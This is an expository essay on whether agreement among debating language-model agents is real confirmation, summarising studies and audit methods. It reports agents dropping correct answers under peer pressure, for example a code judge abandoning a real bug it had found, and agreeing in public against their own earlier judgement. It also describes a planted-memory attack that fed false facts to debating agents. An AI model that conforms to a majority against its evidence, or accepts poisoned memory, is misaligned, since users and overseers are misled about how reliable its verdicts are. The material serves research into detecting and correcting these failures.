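Suppose an agent answers a kind of question on which it is right 70 percent of the time. A second agent reads the answer and agrees with it. If the second agent accepts 95 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones, the probability that the answer is right rises to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 0.71.

If the second agent accepts 95 percent of the first agent's right answers but only 30 percent of its wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.88. A user sees only that the two agents agree, not how often the second accepts wrong answers. The second agent's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that it would have disagreed more often if the first agent had been wrong.

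| Second agent | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Answer is right, if it agrees | Answer is right, if it dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reader | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Indifferent reader | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Critical reader | 95% | 30% | 88% | 14% |
| Independent agent, right 70% of the time on yes/no questions | 70% | 30% | 84% | 50% |

The indifferent reader disagrees more often than it agrees, yet its agreement adds no evidence. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) makes this point about counting the experts on each side of a dispute. A guru's blind followers believe whatever the guru believes, true or false, so they add nothing to the guru's opinion, however many of them there are. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 80 or 40 percent of the time, if that person is no more likely to follow when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman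 calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied that a follower who thinks critically does add something. Goldman's own account allows for this, since he describes a person who listens to another's reasons, considers objections the other never thought of, and accepts the conclusion only after finding that the objections fail. In the table, this kind of reader is worth more than a second agent working independently, which can happen whenever agents are better at finding mistakes in written reasoning than at avoiding them in their own.

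The same test applies to every further agent, given what the earlier ones have said. If four critical readers each have an independent chance of catching a wrong answer, their agreement raises the probability that the answer is right to 99.6 percent. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same mistakes, the probability stays at 88 percent.

In *Belief Dependence* (2019), the philosopher Zach Barnett suggests asking whether one should have expected the agreement in advance. If two thinkers, or twenty, were certain to reach the same conclusion, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the belief of any one of them. Debates between language models come close to this case when they nearly always end in unanimity.

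### What makes an agent change its answer

Batra and colleagues studied how agents come to accept a peer's answer. Their questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse. Three copies of a model either debated for three rounds or, in the reflection control, reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds.

For each response that changed an agent's answer, the researchers cut the text off before the agent had written any reasoning and checked which option the model already favoured. This option matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4 percent of cases in debate and 22.3 percent under reflection on Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4 and 35.4 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5 and 12.6 percent on Gemma-4-E4B. In roughly half to two thirds of the changes in debate, reading the peers' messages was therefore enough to settle the new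 answer, and the reasoning written afterwards may have played no part in the choice.

Some of the difference between debate and reflection is unsurprising. A debating agent that changes its mind usually finds its new answer in the messages it has just read, whereas an agent reflecting alone has to work the answer out. An agent that decides early isn't necessarily being uncritical, since it may recognise a good argument as it reads.

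Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Reasoning about a different question cut it from 43 points to 4.6. Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect, but most of the narrowing happened under reflection, where agents had no peers. The match rate there rose from 22 to 48 percent, while in debate it fell only from 65 to 53. The unrelated reasoning may simply have made the agents less likely to keep their previous answers.

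Batra and colleagues measured how much each part of a peer's message changed an agent's odds of choosing the peer's answer over its own. On Qwen, the bare answer multiplied those odds by 1.8, and the reasoning without its final line multiplied them by 3.7. Reasoning also had a larger effect than the bare answer on Gemma, and on Llama for the moral questions. This is encouraging, because an agent that responds to reasons could be a critical reader, but reasoning usually reveals the answer even without the last line, so part of its effect may be the effect of the answer.

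Agents were also influenced by things unrelated to a response's content. When the researchers swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous opinion, the odds in favour of that text rose by a factor of 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

The description of a peer also affected its influence. Changing its stated track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds in its favour by 1.7 to 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama but multiplied the odds by 2.2 on Gemma. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Track record is a more sensible guide than status, but the agents could not check it. A label that makes an agent more willing to accept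 both right and wrong answers brings that agent closer to being a non-discriminating reflector.

### Small gains in accuracy, more unanimous errors

Debate changed many answers but improved the group's decisions only slightly. Batra and colleagues compared a vote on the agents' first answers with the majority answer after three rounds of debate. They used multiple-choice questions that had a known answer and to which every agent gave a readable reply.

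| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective votes of three agents after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective votes of three agents after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

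Including the unreadable replies would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, because most of them came in the first round and would have counted against the vote.

After debate, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer for 9.8 percent of questions on Qwen, up from 6.6 percent, and for 19.2 percent on Llama, up from 11.8 percent. The group's decision after debate was wrong on 10.8 percent of questions on Qwen, so all three agents agreed on about nine in ten of the group's wrong answers. On Llama, they agreed on about 86 percent of them.

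The test for a single reader also works for a whole group. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on its answer 76 percent of the time on both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 percent on Qwen and 43 percent on Llama under reflection. Even if the agents had always agreed on the majority's answer when it was right, such unanimity would be only about 1.3 times (1/0.76) as likely when the majority was right as when it was wrong. Unanimity would then raise the probability that the answer is right from 88 percent to at most 91 percent on Qwen, and from 77 percent to at most 82 percent on Llama. Under reflection, the limits would be 93 percent on Qwen and 89 percent on Llama.

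Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions. Among questions on which the agents had first disagreed, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes at the end, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone. The figures for reflection make the agents look more independent than they usually are, because they leave out every question on which the agents agreed from the start, whether they were right or wrong. The table covers all questions with a known answer, and the difference there is smaller because even agents that reflected alone had many errors in common.

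By the twelfth round of debate, 94 to 99 percent of the groups that initially disagreed had become unanimous, compared with about 36 percent under reflection. In the three-round debates, groups that began split two to one and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. Between turns 6 and 11, the debating agents wrote about eight million tokens of what looked like reassessment, but their answers hardly changed.

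### How quickly disagreement disappears

Most of the agreement can form in a single round, even among different models. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven language models from seven providers to judge whether 600 programs were correct. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model first judged alone, then read the other six verdicts with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and judged again. Extensive tests showed which programs worked.

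Among the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round of debate, and to 99.3 percent after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent, a gain of two programs. In a slightly larger sample, 96 percent of changes of verdict were towards the majority that the judge had seen. One judge that had found a real bug abandoned its finding and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

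The number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22, and by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. Before the debate, a split vote was only a weak sign of error, since split verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time and unanimous ones 7 percent. Shu concludes that debate erased a warning sign, because 16 of the 24 initial errors had come with a split vote, but 60 percent of all these programs had a split vote too.

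Close votes were a much better warning that the majority might be wrong. Across all 600 programs, the first majority was right on 65 percent of four-to-three votes and 86 percent of the rest. Only 10 of the 291 programs began with a four-to-three vote, because judges more often gave unreadable replies on contested programs, and Shu had to drop those programs. The loss of warning signs is therefore probably worse than the 291 programs suggest. It also made the panel's decisions harder to correct. Before debate, replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test run could correct two decisions, but after debate it could change none.

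Shu repeated the first round with parts of the peers' messages left out. The results below cover 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| (First verdicts) | 43.2% | |
| A request for a careful second look, with no peers | 83.6% | 80% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69% |
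| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 92% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

A second look alone produced four fifths of the rise in unanimity. Adding real verdicts brought that share to 92 percent, and adding excerpts of reasoning produced only the last 4.3 percentage points, part of which may be due to the longer prompt. Random verdicts did not increase unanimity beyond a second look, but about 90 percent of the changes went towards the random majority's verdict.

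Shu's judges converged on a second look, which is hard to reconcile with other experiments. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, most groups that began divided were still divided after twelve rounds of reflection. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of numerical estimates, the spread of answers within a team nearly doubled when agents revised alone and fell by almost four fifths when they saw their peers' answers. Randomness may explain the difference, because Shu's judges always gave their most probable reply, whereas the agents in the other two experiments sampled their replies and could keep producing new answers. It may also matter that Shu's judges had only two options. Since agents can converge on a second look, an observer can't assume that those who converge during a debate do so because of one another.

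The numerical estimates also show that agents can agree closely and still be far from the truth. In the main experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, teams of five copies estimated quantities and then revised twice after reading one another's answers. The middle half of a team's estimates typically spanned a factor of 1.6 before the exchange and about 3 percent afterwards, a fall of 93 percent on the study's logarithmic scale. The average error after debate was still 2.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 170. This was only 2.1 percent below the error of a single agent, although each team produced fifteen answers instead of one, and simple averaging accounted for more than half of the reduction. Debate improved the teams' estimates for eight of the 15 models and worsened them for four.

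In a second set of runs, agents that revised alone improved about as much as those that read their peers' answers. The small gain therefore seems to come from revising, while reading peers seems to produce the agreement. In about a fifth of the teams, a software fault showed agents a wrong number from a peer, but excluding those teams did not change the comparison.

### Agreement in public only

An agent may also agree in public with an answer that it rejected in private. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 cases from areas such as hiring, content moderation and workplace safety. Four agents first decided alone whether to approve each case, block it or refer it for review. They then decided again after reading comments that hinted, without stating any votes, that the group favoured a plausible but wrong option.

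Every model became less accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 78 to 61 percent and Qwen2.5-7B from 77 to 29 percent. In 47 percent of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, at least three of the four agents were right alone but at most one was right afterwards. The agents were often wrong about what the others had privately chosen.

These comments were scripted to point the wrong way, so the size of the fall doesn't show how often agents mislead one another in an ordinary debate, but agents can evidently give up a right answer without seeing any argument or vote against it. In another version, where agents also saw what the others had decided independently, they gave the right answer in 62 to 100 percent of the cases in which the comments alone had led them to abandon it. They may have recognised their mistake, or they may have followed a different majority that happened to be right.

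### Debate against voting

If debate mostly spreads the majority's answer, a vote on the agents' first answers should do about as well with less computation. Choi and colleagues argue for this with mathematics and experiments.

In one mathematical model of debate, each reply that an agent reads adds one to its weight for the answer given. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one. On average, three of the five replies are right, so each agent's weights become 9 and 6, and its credence in the right answer is still 60 percent. Credence can rise or fall in a single debate, but its expected value stays the same in every round, which makes the process a martingale. The proof requires that the agents whose replies an agent reads have, on average, the same credence as that agent, as they do when identical agents all read one another.

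The theorem assumes that agents count right and wrong replies in the same way. In Goldman's terms, they are non-discriminating reflectors, so it is unsurprising that debate doesn't improve them on average. The theorem therefore can't show that real agents can't recognise a better argument. Measurements are more informative on this point. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of five agents barely changed over the rounds. If agents get no more accurate but their answers become more alike, a vote after the debate will correct fewer errors than a vote before it.

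On Qwen2.5-7B, the best form of debate averaged 73.8 percent over the seven benchmarks, about three points below voting without debate. Nearly all of the gap comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting reached 99 percent and this form of debate reached 76. Both averaged about 73 percent on the other six. On Llama-3.1-8B, voting stayed about two points ahead of the best debate even when arithmetic is excluded. Longer debates usually did worse. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates were practically tied on the two benchmarks tested.

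Choi and colleagues improved their debates by making the agents conform more. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they switched to the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both versions raised Qwen's average accuracy to about 76 percent after two rounds, close to the accuracy of voting. A third version, in which agents could not change a right answer once they had given it, reached 82 to 84 percent. It requires knowing the right answer, so nobody can use it in practice, but it shows how much debate could gain if agents were better at keeping correct answers.

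Ordinary debate sometimes did better than voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate reached 84.2 percent on professional medicine questions, against 82.4 for voting. Without roles, debate on Qwen2.5-7B led by about one to two points on the same subject and by up to three on common-sense questions, while voting did better on both with Llama-3.1-8B.

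Batra and colleagues report the largest gain from debate, 15 points over voting for Qwen3.5-9B on questions from academic disciplines, with no gain or a loss on every other type of question. The academic result is plausible, since other agents can check a worked solution. But it is hard to reconcile with their main comparison, where accuracy on all knowledge questions rose only from 87.8 to 88.9 percent. Academic questions make up more than a third of that group, so a 15-point gain on them should have raised the total by about five points, unless debate did considerably worse on the rest. The 15 points may instead include questions on which an agent's first reply was unreadable.

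Debate may also prevent damage from extra turns. Llama-3.1-8B agents were more accurate after debate than after reflection, because reconsidering alone made them worse. Stopping after the first answers also avoids that damage. For small models answering questions with fixed options, there is little evidence so far that debate beats a vote by more than a point or two. The experiments provide much less evidence about stronger models or about tasks in which an agent can check a peer's work by running it.

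### Whether dependence does any harm

One might object that dependence created by debate is harmless, because agents are supposed to influence one another. Suppose five independent agents are each wrong 30 percent of the time on yes/no questions, and after comparing answers they all adopt the majority's. Their errors are now perfectly correlated, so by the usual formula they count as a single vote. Yet each agent, and therefore the group, is now wrong only 16.3 percent of the time, down from 30.

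The objection is right about accuracy. When the effective number of votes is close to 1, the agents succeed and fail together, but they don't necessarily fail often. The harm comes from counting the five final answers as new evidence. A user who treats them as independent votes will expect a unanimous answer to be wrong about once in 70 questions, when it is wrong about once in six. Barnett's rule counts the five final beliefs as one, which gives the correct accuracy of 83.7 percent.

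Agents that adopt the majority's answer also hide how close the first vote was.

| First split | How often it occurs | Majority is right | Share of all the group's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% | 1% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% | 17% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% | 81% |

Before the agents talk, a user can see that a three-to-two answer deserves another look. Afterwards, the user can't tell it from one that began as four-to-one or unanimous. This doesn't matter if someone has kept the first answers, or if the user would have accepted the majority's answer anyway.

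Dependence reduces accuracy when agents follow something other than the majority. If the five agents all adopt the answer of one member chosen at random, they are wrong 30 percent of the time and lose all the accuracy they would have gained by voting. If they follow a confident member that is wrong 40 percent of the time, the group does worse than its average member did alone. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses the same possibility in disputes among philosophers, who can form a group less competent than its members when they depend on one another.

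The debates that Batra et al. and Shu observed mostly resemble the harmless case. The agents usually moved to the first majority's answer, and the group was about as accurate as a vote would have been. But in the arithmetic debates of Choi et al., a majority of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B had the right answer on 99 percent of problems before they talked, and on only 67 percent after three rounds in which every agent read all the others.

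## How to test whether agreement is confirmation

The record of a debate shows who agreed with whom, who changed sides and when. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that no analysis of such records can reveal whether a consensus is right if the agents see the truth only through a *shared representation*. Agents see the truth this way when their answers depend on it only through features they all use, such as a reading of the question that they all learned in training.

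### What the answers alone can't show

Suppose several agents judge whether proofs are valid, but can detect only whether a proof looks tidy or messy. Half of the proofs look tidy, and every agent accepts those and rejects the rest. If 90 percent of tidy proofs and 10 percent of messy proofs are valid, the agents are right 90 percent of the time. If those percentages are reversed, they are right 10 percent of the time. In both cases the agents unanimously accept half of the proofs and reject the other half, so their verdicts look the same.

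The general proof works in the same way. Take all the items that look alike to the agents. Among these, the group's verdict can vary only by chance, in a way that has nothing to do with the truth. If the group accepts a share g of these items, and a share v of them are valid, it is right with probability

gv + (1 − g)(1 − v).

The verdicts depend only on g, so as v goes from 0 to 1, the pattern of verdicts stays the same while accuracy goes from 1 − g to g. So if the group always gives the same verdict on items that look alike, its accuracy over all items could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

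Adding more agents doesn't help, because none of them can tell which tidy proofs are invalid. Even in the favourable case, where most tidy proofs are valid, no way of combining the agents' verdicts can bring the error rate below 10 percent.

The theorem assumes that the representation stays the same as agents join, and that the observer doesn't already know how it relates to the truth. An observer who knows that the agents do better than chance can rule out the reversed case, but can't learn this from the verdicts. Statistical methods that estimate agents' error rates without known answers have the same problem. They may find a hidden state that the agents respond to, but the observer has to assume that this state is the truth. An agent that runs a proof checker brings in information from outside the shared representation, so the 10 percent limit may no longer hold.

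Agreement can still be useful in practice. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, but Kohli needed human labels to measure this.

### What each kind of evidence adds

Chang and Zhang illustrate the limits with a hypothetical conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them. Human experts judge only those 200 and accept 120. The AI reviewers have in effect agreed to reject the other 800, and the organisers want to know how many of those are acceptable.

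| Evidence | Assumption about the reviewers | Acceptable papers missed | Share of acceptable papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations alone | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Experts' verdicts on the 200 | None | 0 to 800 | 13% to 100% |
| Which reviewers nominated each accepted paper | They tend to find the same papers | 150 to 800 | 13% to 44% |
| Expert verdicts on 192 random papers from the 800 | None | Within 50 of the true number, with 95% confidence | Depends on the result |

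The nominations would be the same whether the experts accepted all 200 papers or none. The experts found 60 percent of the nominated papers acceptable, but their verdicts provide no evidence about papers that weren't nominated.

The overlap between reviewers gives a minimum for the number of acceptable papers that all three missed. Each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair shared another 6, and all three nominated 12. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 nominated 36, and reviewer 2 also nominated 6 of those, or one in six. If reviewer 2 also found one in six of the acceptable papers that the other two missed, the 30 that reviewer 2 alone found imply a total of 180, of which nobody found 150. If the reviewers tend to notice the same papers, reviewer 2 found a smaller share of the papers that the other two missed, and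 the number that nobody found is higher than 150.

This reasoning fails if the reviewers specialise in different topics, since their nominations would then overlap very little even if they missed nothing. Overlap also cannot show that few papers were missed, because a good paper that no AI reviewer can recognise will not be nominated.

The organisers can get 200 more expert reviews. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would add at most about 30 acceptable papers, as many as each of the first three found alone. The audit of 192 papers would use nearly all 200 reviews, but it would measure the number of papers missed without assuming anything about the reviewers. If at least 150 papers were missed, the audit would also find at least 36 of them on average. The number of papers to audit doesn't grow with the number of AI reviewers.

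### Comparing, rerunning and deleting

The easiest test is to record agents' answers before they interact and compare them with their final answers. If five agents agree at the end but began split three to two, some of them changed their answers, and the final tally isn't five independent votes. If all five agreed from the start, conversation didn't produce the agreement, but shared training, prompts or evidence may have, and this test can't detect those causes.

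In a debate where agents speak in turn, only the first speaker's opening answer is free of the others' influence. *When Order Matters* (2026) therefore uses answers that agents gave on their own, outside the debate, as the starting point. On about 45 percent of questions, a stronger and a weaker side started with different answers and the debate adopted one of the two. The paper counts how often each side's answer was adopted on those questions.

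The reflection control shows how much of a rise in agreement comes from the extra turns and how much from reading peers. But it gives an average over many questions, so it can't show whether agents copied one another on a particular question. It also misses errors that agents reach alone. If all the copies of a model switch to the same wrong answer when they reconsider, both debate and reflection end with every agent agreeing on that answer.

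An experimenter can find out which votes depend on a message by deleting it and asking the agents again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines the influence of a piece of information this way, using four new answers for each piece removed. With only four answers, an agent that would say yes half the time without the message has a 1 in 16 chance of saying no every time, and the message will then appear to have caused its original yes.

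Deleting a message also fails to detect reinforcement. If the message supports an answer that the agent would give anyway, removing it changes nothing, so the test counts it as having no influence. The same happens when several messages make the same point. If an agent follows the majority and its four peers all agree, removing one peer's message leaves the majority unchanged. Each message then appears to have no influence, although together they determined the agent's answer. To detect their combined influence, the experimenter has to remove several messages at once.

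The parts of a single message can interact too. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, a peer's whole message multiplied the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would adopt the peer's answer by about twice the factor predicted from the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning. For Gemma-4-E4B, the factor was about a third smaller than predicted.

Deleting the peers' messages from the prompt is safer than blocking them inside the model. The same researchers left the messages in the prompt but cut the attention links that carry information from earlier text to later text. This removed all of the messages' effect on Llama and Gemma, but only 80 percent of it on Qwen3.5-9B, where three quarters of the layers carry context forward in another way.

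*ARGORA* (2026) takes a map of the arguments in a discussion and removes one link between arguments at a time, looking for a link whose removal changes the winning answer. This can show that a decision rests on a single argument. But the calculation uses only the map, so an agent asked again without that argument might still give the same answer.

### Tracing conclusions to their evidence

Detecting agreement that comes from a shared source requires a record of where each claim came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a strict rule for using such records. The rule is to trace each claim back through everything it depends on to its original sources, and to count two claims as independent only if both have at least one recognised source and they have none in common. If agent A relies on a web page, and agent B relies on a sensor log and a summary of that page, their claims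 fail the test, even if the log alone would have been enough to support B's claim.

The rule catches repeated evidence only if the record is complete. Two newspaper articles look independent if nobody recorded that both repeat one press release, and errors learned in training don't appear in the record. Even a complete record doesn't show that a source is accurate. He and Yu tested their system on 24 cases that they wrote themselves. It let through none of the 19 unsupported claims and kept all five supported ones. The test involved no language models, and the software didn't implement full tracing through the graph of sources, so the results provide little evidence about the independence rule.

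The record must also stay intact at each hand-over between agents. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with five checks on an agent's output. The output must have the right format, contain a claim, and keep the claim's support status, source, evidence and history of earlier hand-overs. The measure covers one stage at a time. If 95 percent of claims pass at each of five stages, and failures are independent, only 77 percent pass at every stage.

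A record of sources can still be misleading. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, distinguishes the evidence available to an agent from the evidence it used, and the sources it cites from those that support its claim. Tracing therefore works best when combined with deleting sources, which can show whether the answer depended on them.

Agents don't reliably take repetition into account, even when they could. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models fictional claims with networks of linked evidence. Five paths led either to one study, which appeared for instance as a result, a conclusion and a table entry, or to five different studies. The wording of the evidence was the same in both cases. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the claim.

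| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B treated four repeats of one study almost like four new studies. Qwen3-1.7B hardly responded to repeats or new studies. The other two models became less confident after repeats and more confident after new studies, which is closer to how a model should respond. Asking a model how many sources it has seen isn't a good substitute for measuring how its confidence changes. Qwen3-8B counted five sources when there was only one, but its confidence didn't rise.

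Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to seek out distinct sources and stop revisiting old ones. Its accuracy on the fictional claims rose by 41.5 percentage points, and it repeated itself much less. But it also stopped earlier. When six sources were available, it reached about a third of them, down from more than four fifths before training. Its accuracy on real scientific claims also fell. A simpler remedy, grouping the paths from one study before the model read them, nearly removed the effect of repeats and preserved the response to new studies.

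### Outside agents and outside standards

An agent from another developer can expose errors that come from one developer's training. Jo and colleagues saw a correlation between the errors of OpenAI's models only after they added models from other companies. But this test won't reveal errors that all companies' models share, and different models often give the same wrong answer.

The new agent's agreement adds evidence only if the agent rejects the panel's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Testing this requires questions with known answers, because we can't tell from the agent's company or architecture.

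A random audit checks a sample of the answers on which the agents agreed against an outside standard, such as an expert's verdict, a measurement or a program's actual behaviour. If 300 answers drawn at random contain no error, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the agreed answers are wrong. The audit can detect shared errors whatever their cause, including errors that no agent could have noticed.

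An audit doesn't detect errors that are also in the standard it uses. If the auditor is another language model, it may make the same mistakes as the panel and appear to confirm them. An audit also gives only an average, which doesn't show whether any single answer is correct and may no longer hold once the questions or the models change. For questions without a correct answer, such as whether legislators should face term limits, there is no standard to audit against.

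### Passing contradictions on

Tests can reveal a shared error, but agents also need chances to reassess it. Varying which agents interact is one way to keep exposing them to disagreement. Developers can also change how a system stores conflicts, counts votes or permits revisions. The evidence for the practices described here comes only from the people who designed them.

When a shared memory contains two conflicting facts, the software often picks one and hides the other. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested whether debating agents do better if they see both. Three agents running gpt-oss-120b debated questions about long conversations for two rounds, and then a judge gave the answer. The researchers planted false facts in the memory, dated 30 days after the true ones. Depending on the condition, the agents received either the memory's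 top-ranked claim alone or all the conflicting claims with information about their sources.

Khan and colleagues scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. On 122 questions with a planted falsehood, passing along the contradictions raised F1 from 0.116 to 0.456 and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7. Token use was almost the same.

These results come from a second set of runs, for which the researchers raised the limit on each search from 40 candidate facts to 200. At the original limit, the search found only 12 of 51 planted contradictions. The gain on questions with a planted falsehood was 0.084, and successful attacks fell only from 5 to 3, which could be chance. The researchers reported both sets of results. On a second dataset, based on Wikipedia articles, the gain was 0.111 on questions where the search found a conflict, but the gain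 over all questions could have been chance.

The comparison is also biased towards showing both claims, because the attack exploited a ranking that put recent facts first. A better ranking would have hidden the true claim less often. Giving the agents the entire conversation was still more accurate, although it used about 13 times as many tokens.

A filter meant to keep falsehoods out of the memory treated facts as trustworthy if they used names already stored there. It lowered F1 by 0.075, and successful attacks rose from 7 to 9. Every planted falsehood used a stored name, while only 53 percent of the correct answers did. The filter also marked true facts as out of date when newer false ones arrived.

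### Overturning a majority

Developers can also look for cases in which the outvoted agent is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, 686 questions still had a two-to-one split, and the minority was right on 175 of them, or 25.5 percent. Always siding with the minority would have given the wrong answer on the other 511.

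The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the exceptions from 22 features of the debate. Some describe behaviour, such as how often agents changed sides and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Others are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided for itself, it overturned 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

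The classifier's reported gain is probably somewhat inflated. He and colleagues tuned how readily it overturns a majority separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored. One benchmark had only 33 split votes, and they warn that some of the gains may reflect a lucky choice of setting. With a single setting for all benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points.

The method also can't correct a wrong answer that all the agents agree on by the end of the debate, because it acts only when at least one agent dissents. Even a perfect classifier would have left 15.7 percent of the questions wrong, because no agent ended with the right answer to them.

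### Fixing the rules for revision in advance

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes letting agents talk freely but restricting when their official answers may change. A program outside the agents stores each agent's credences. It changes an agent's leading answer only if a message contains evidence that passes a check and meets a rule fixed before the discussion. Otherwise, it keeps the leading answer and may lower the agent's confidence in it. For example, it could lower a credence of 0.80 on a yes/no question to 0.77, a tenth of the way to 0.50.

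By design, the rule doesn't let talk without evidence change an answer, right or wrong. Alqithami applied it to GPT-4o's recorded answers to 3,000 questions in KAIROS, a benchmark for studying peer pressure. The model was right 72.4 percent of the time alone and 69.8 percent after interaction and reflection. Because no evidence was available, the rule blocked all 697 changes and returned accuracy to 72.4 percent. It prevented 327 right answers from becoming wrong but also prevented 249 corrections. The other 121 changes were from one wrong answer to another.

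In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged 200 scientific claims and could change its answers based on evidence. A separate model checked whether retrieved passages supported the new answers.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0% |
| With retrieved passages | 61.5% |
| With passages and messages from a majority urging another answer | 33.5% |
| The same, with the revision rule | 53.0% |

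The rule undid most of the damage from the majority's messages, but the model did even better when it read the passages without pressure or restrictions. The rule's gain over the model alone could be due to chance. The rule let through 20 corrections and 12 new errors, because the checking model was right only half the time when it gave a verdict. So a valid check on the evidence matters as much as the rule.

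Missed evidence also delays agreement on the right answer. If the check misses a valid piece of evidence 80 percent of the time, a correction that could take one round takes five on average.

A simulation shows that a stricter rule for changing answers can sharply reduce accuracy. Twenty-five agents, about 26 percent of them right at the start, passed around five pieces of evidence, each with a 20 percent chance of being mislabeled. When agents could change their answers after seeing three matching labels, 91.5 percent were right after eight rounds. Agents that followed the evidence without a threshold did equally well. When all five labels had to match, accuracy was 51 percent, and agents took about twice as long on average to reach their first right answer. All five labels are correct only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and in nearly all other cases the agents had to keep their first answers.

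Requiring more matching labels didn't make the agents more accurate when one error could reverse all five labels together. Accuracy was about 84 percent whether the rule required one, three or five matching labels.
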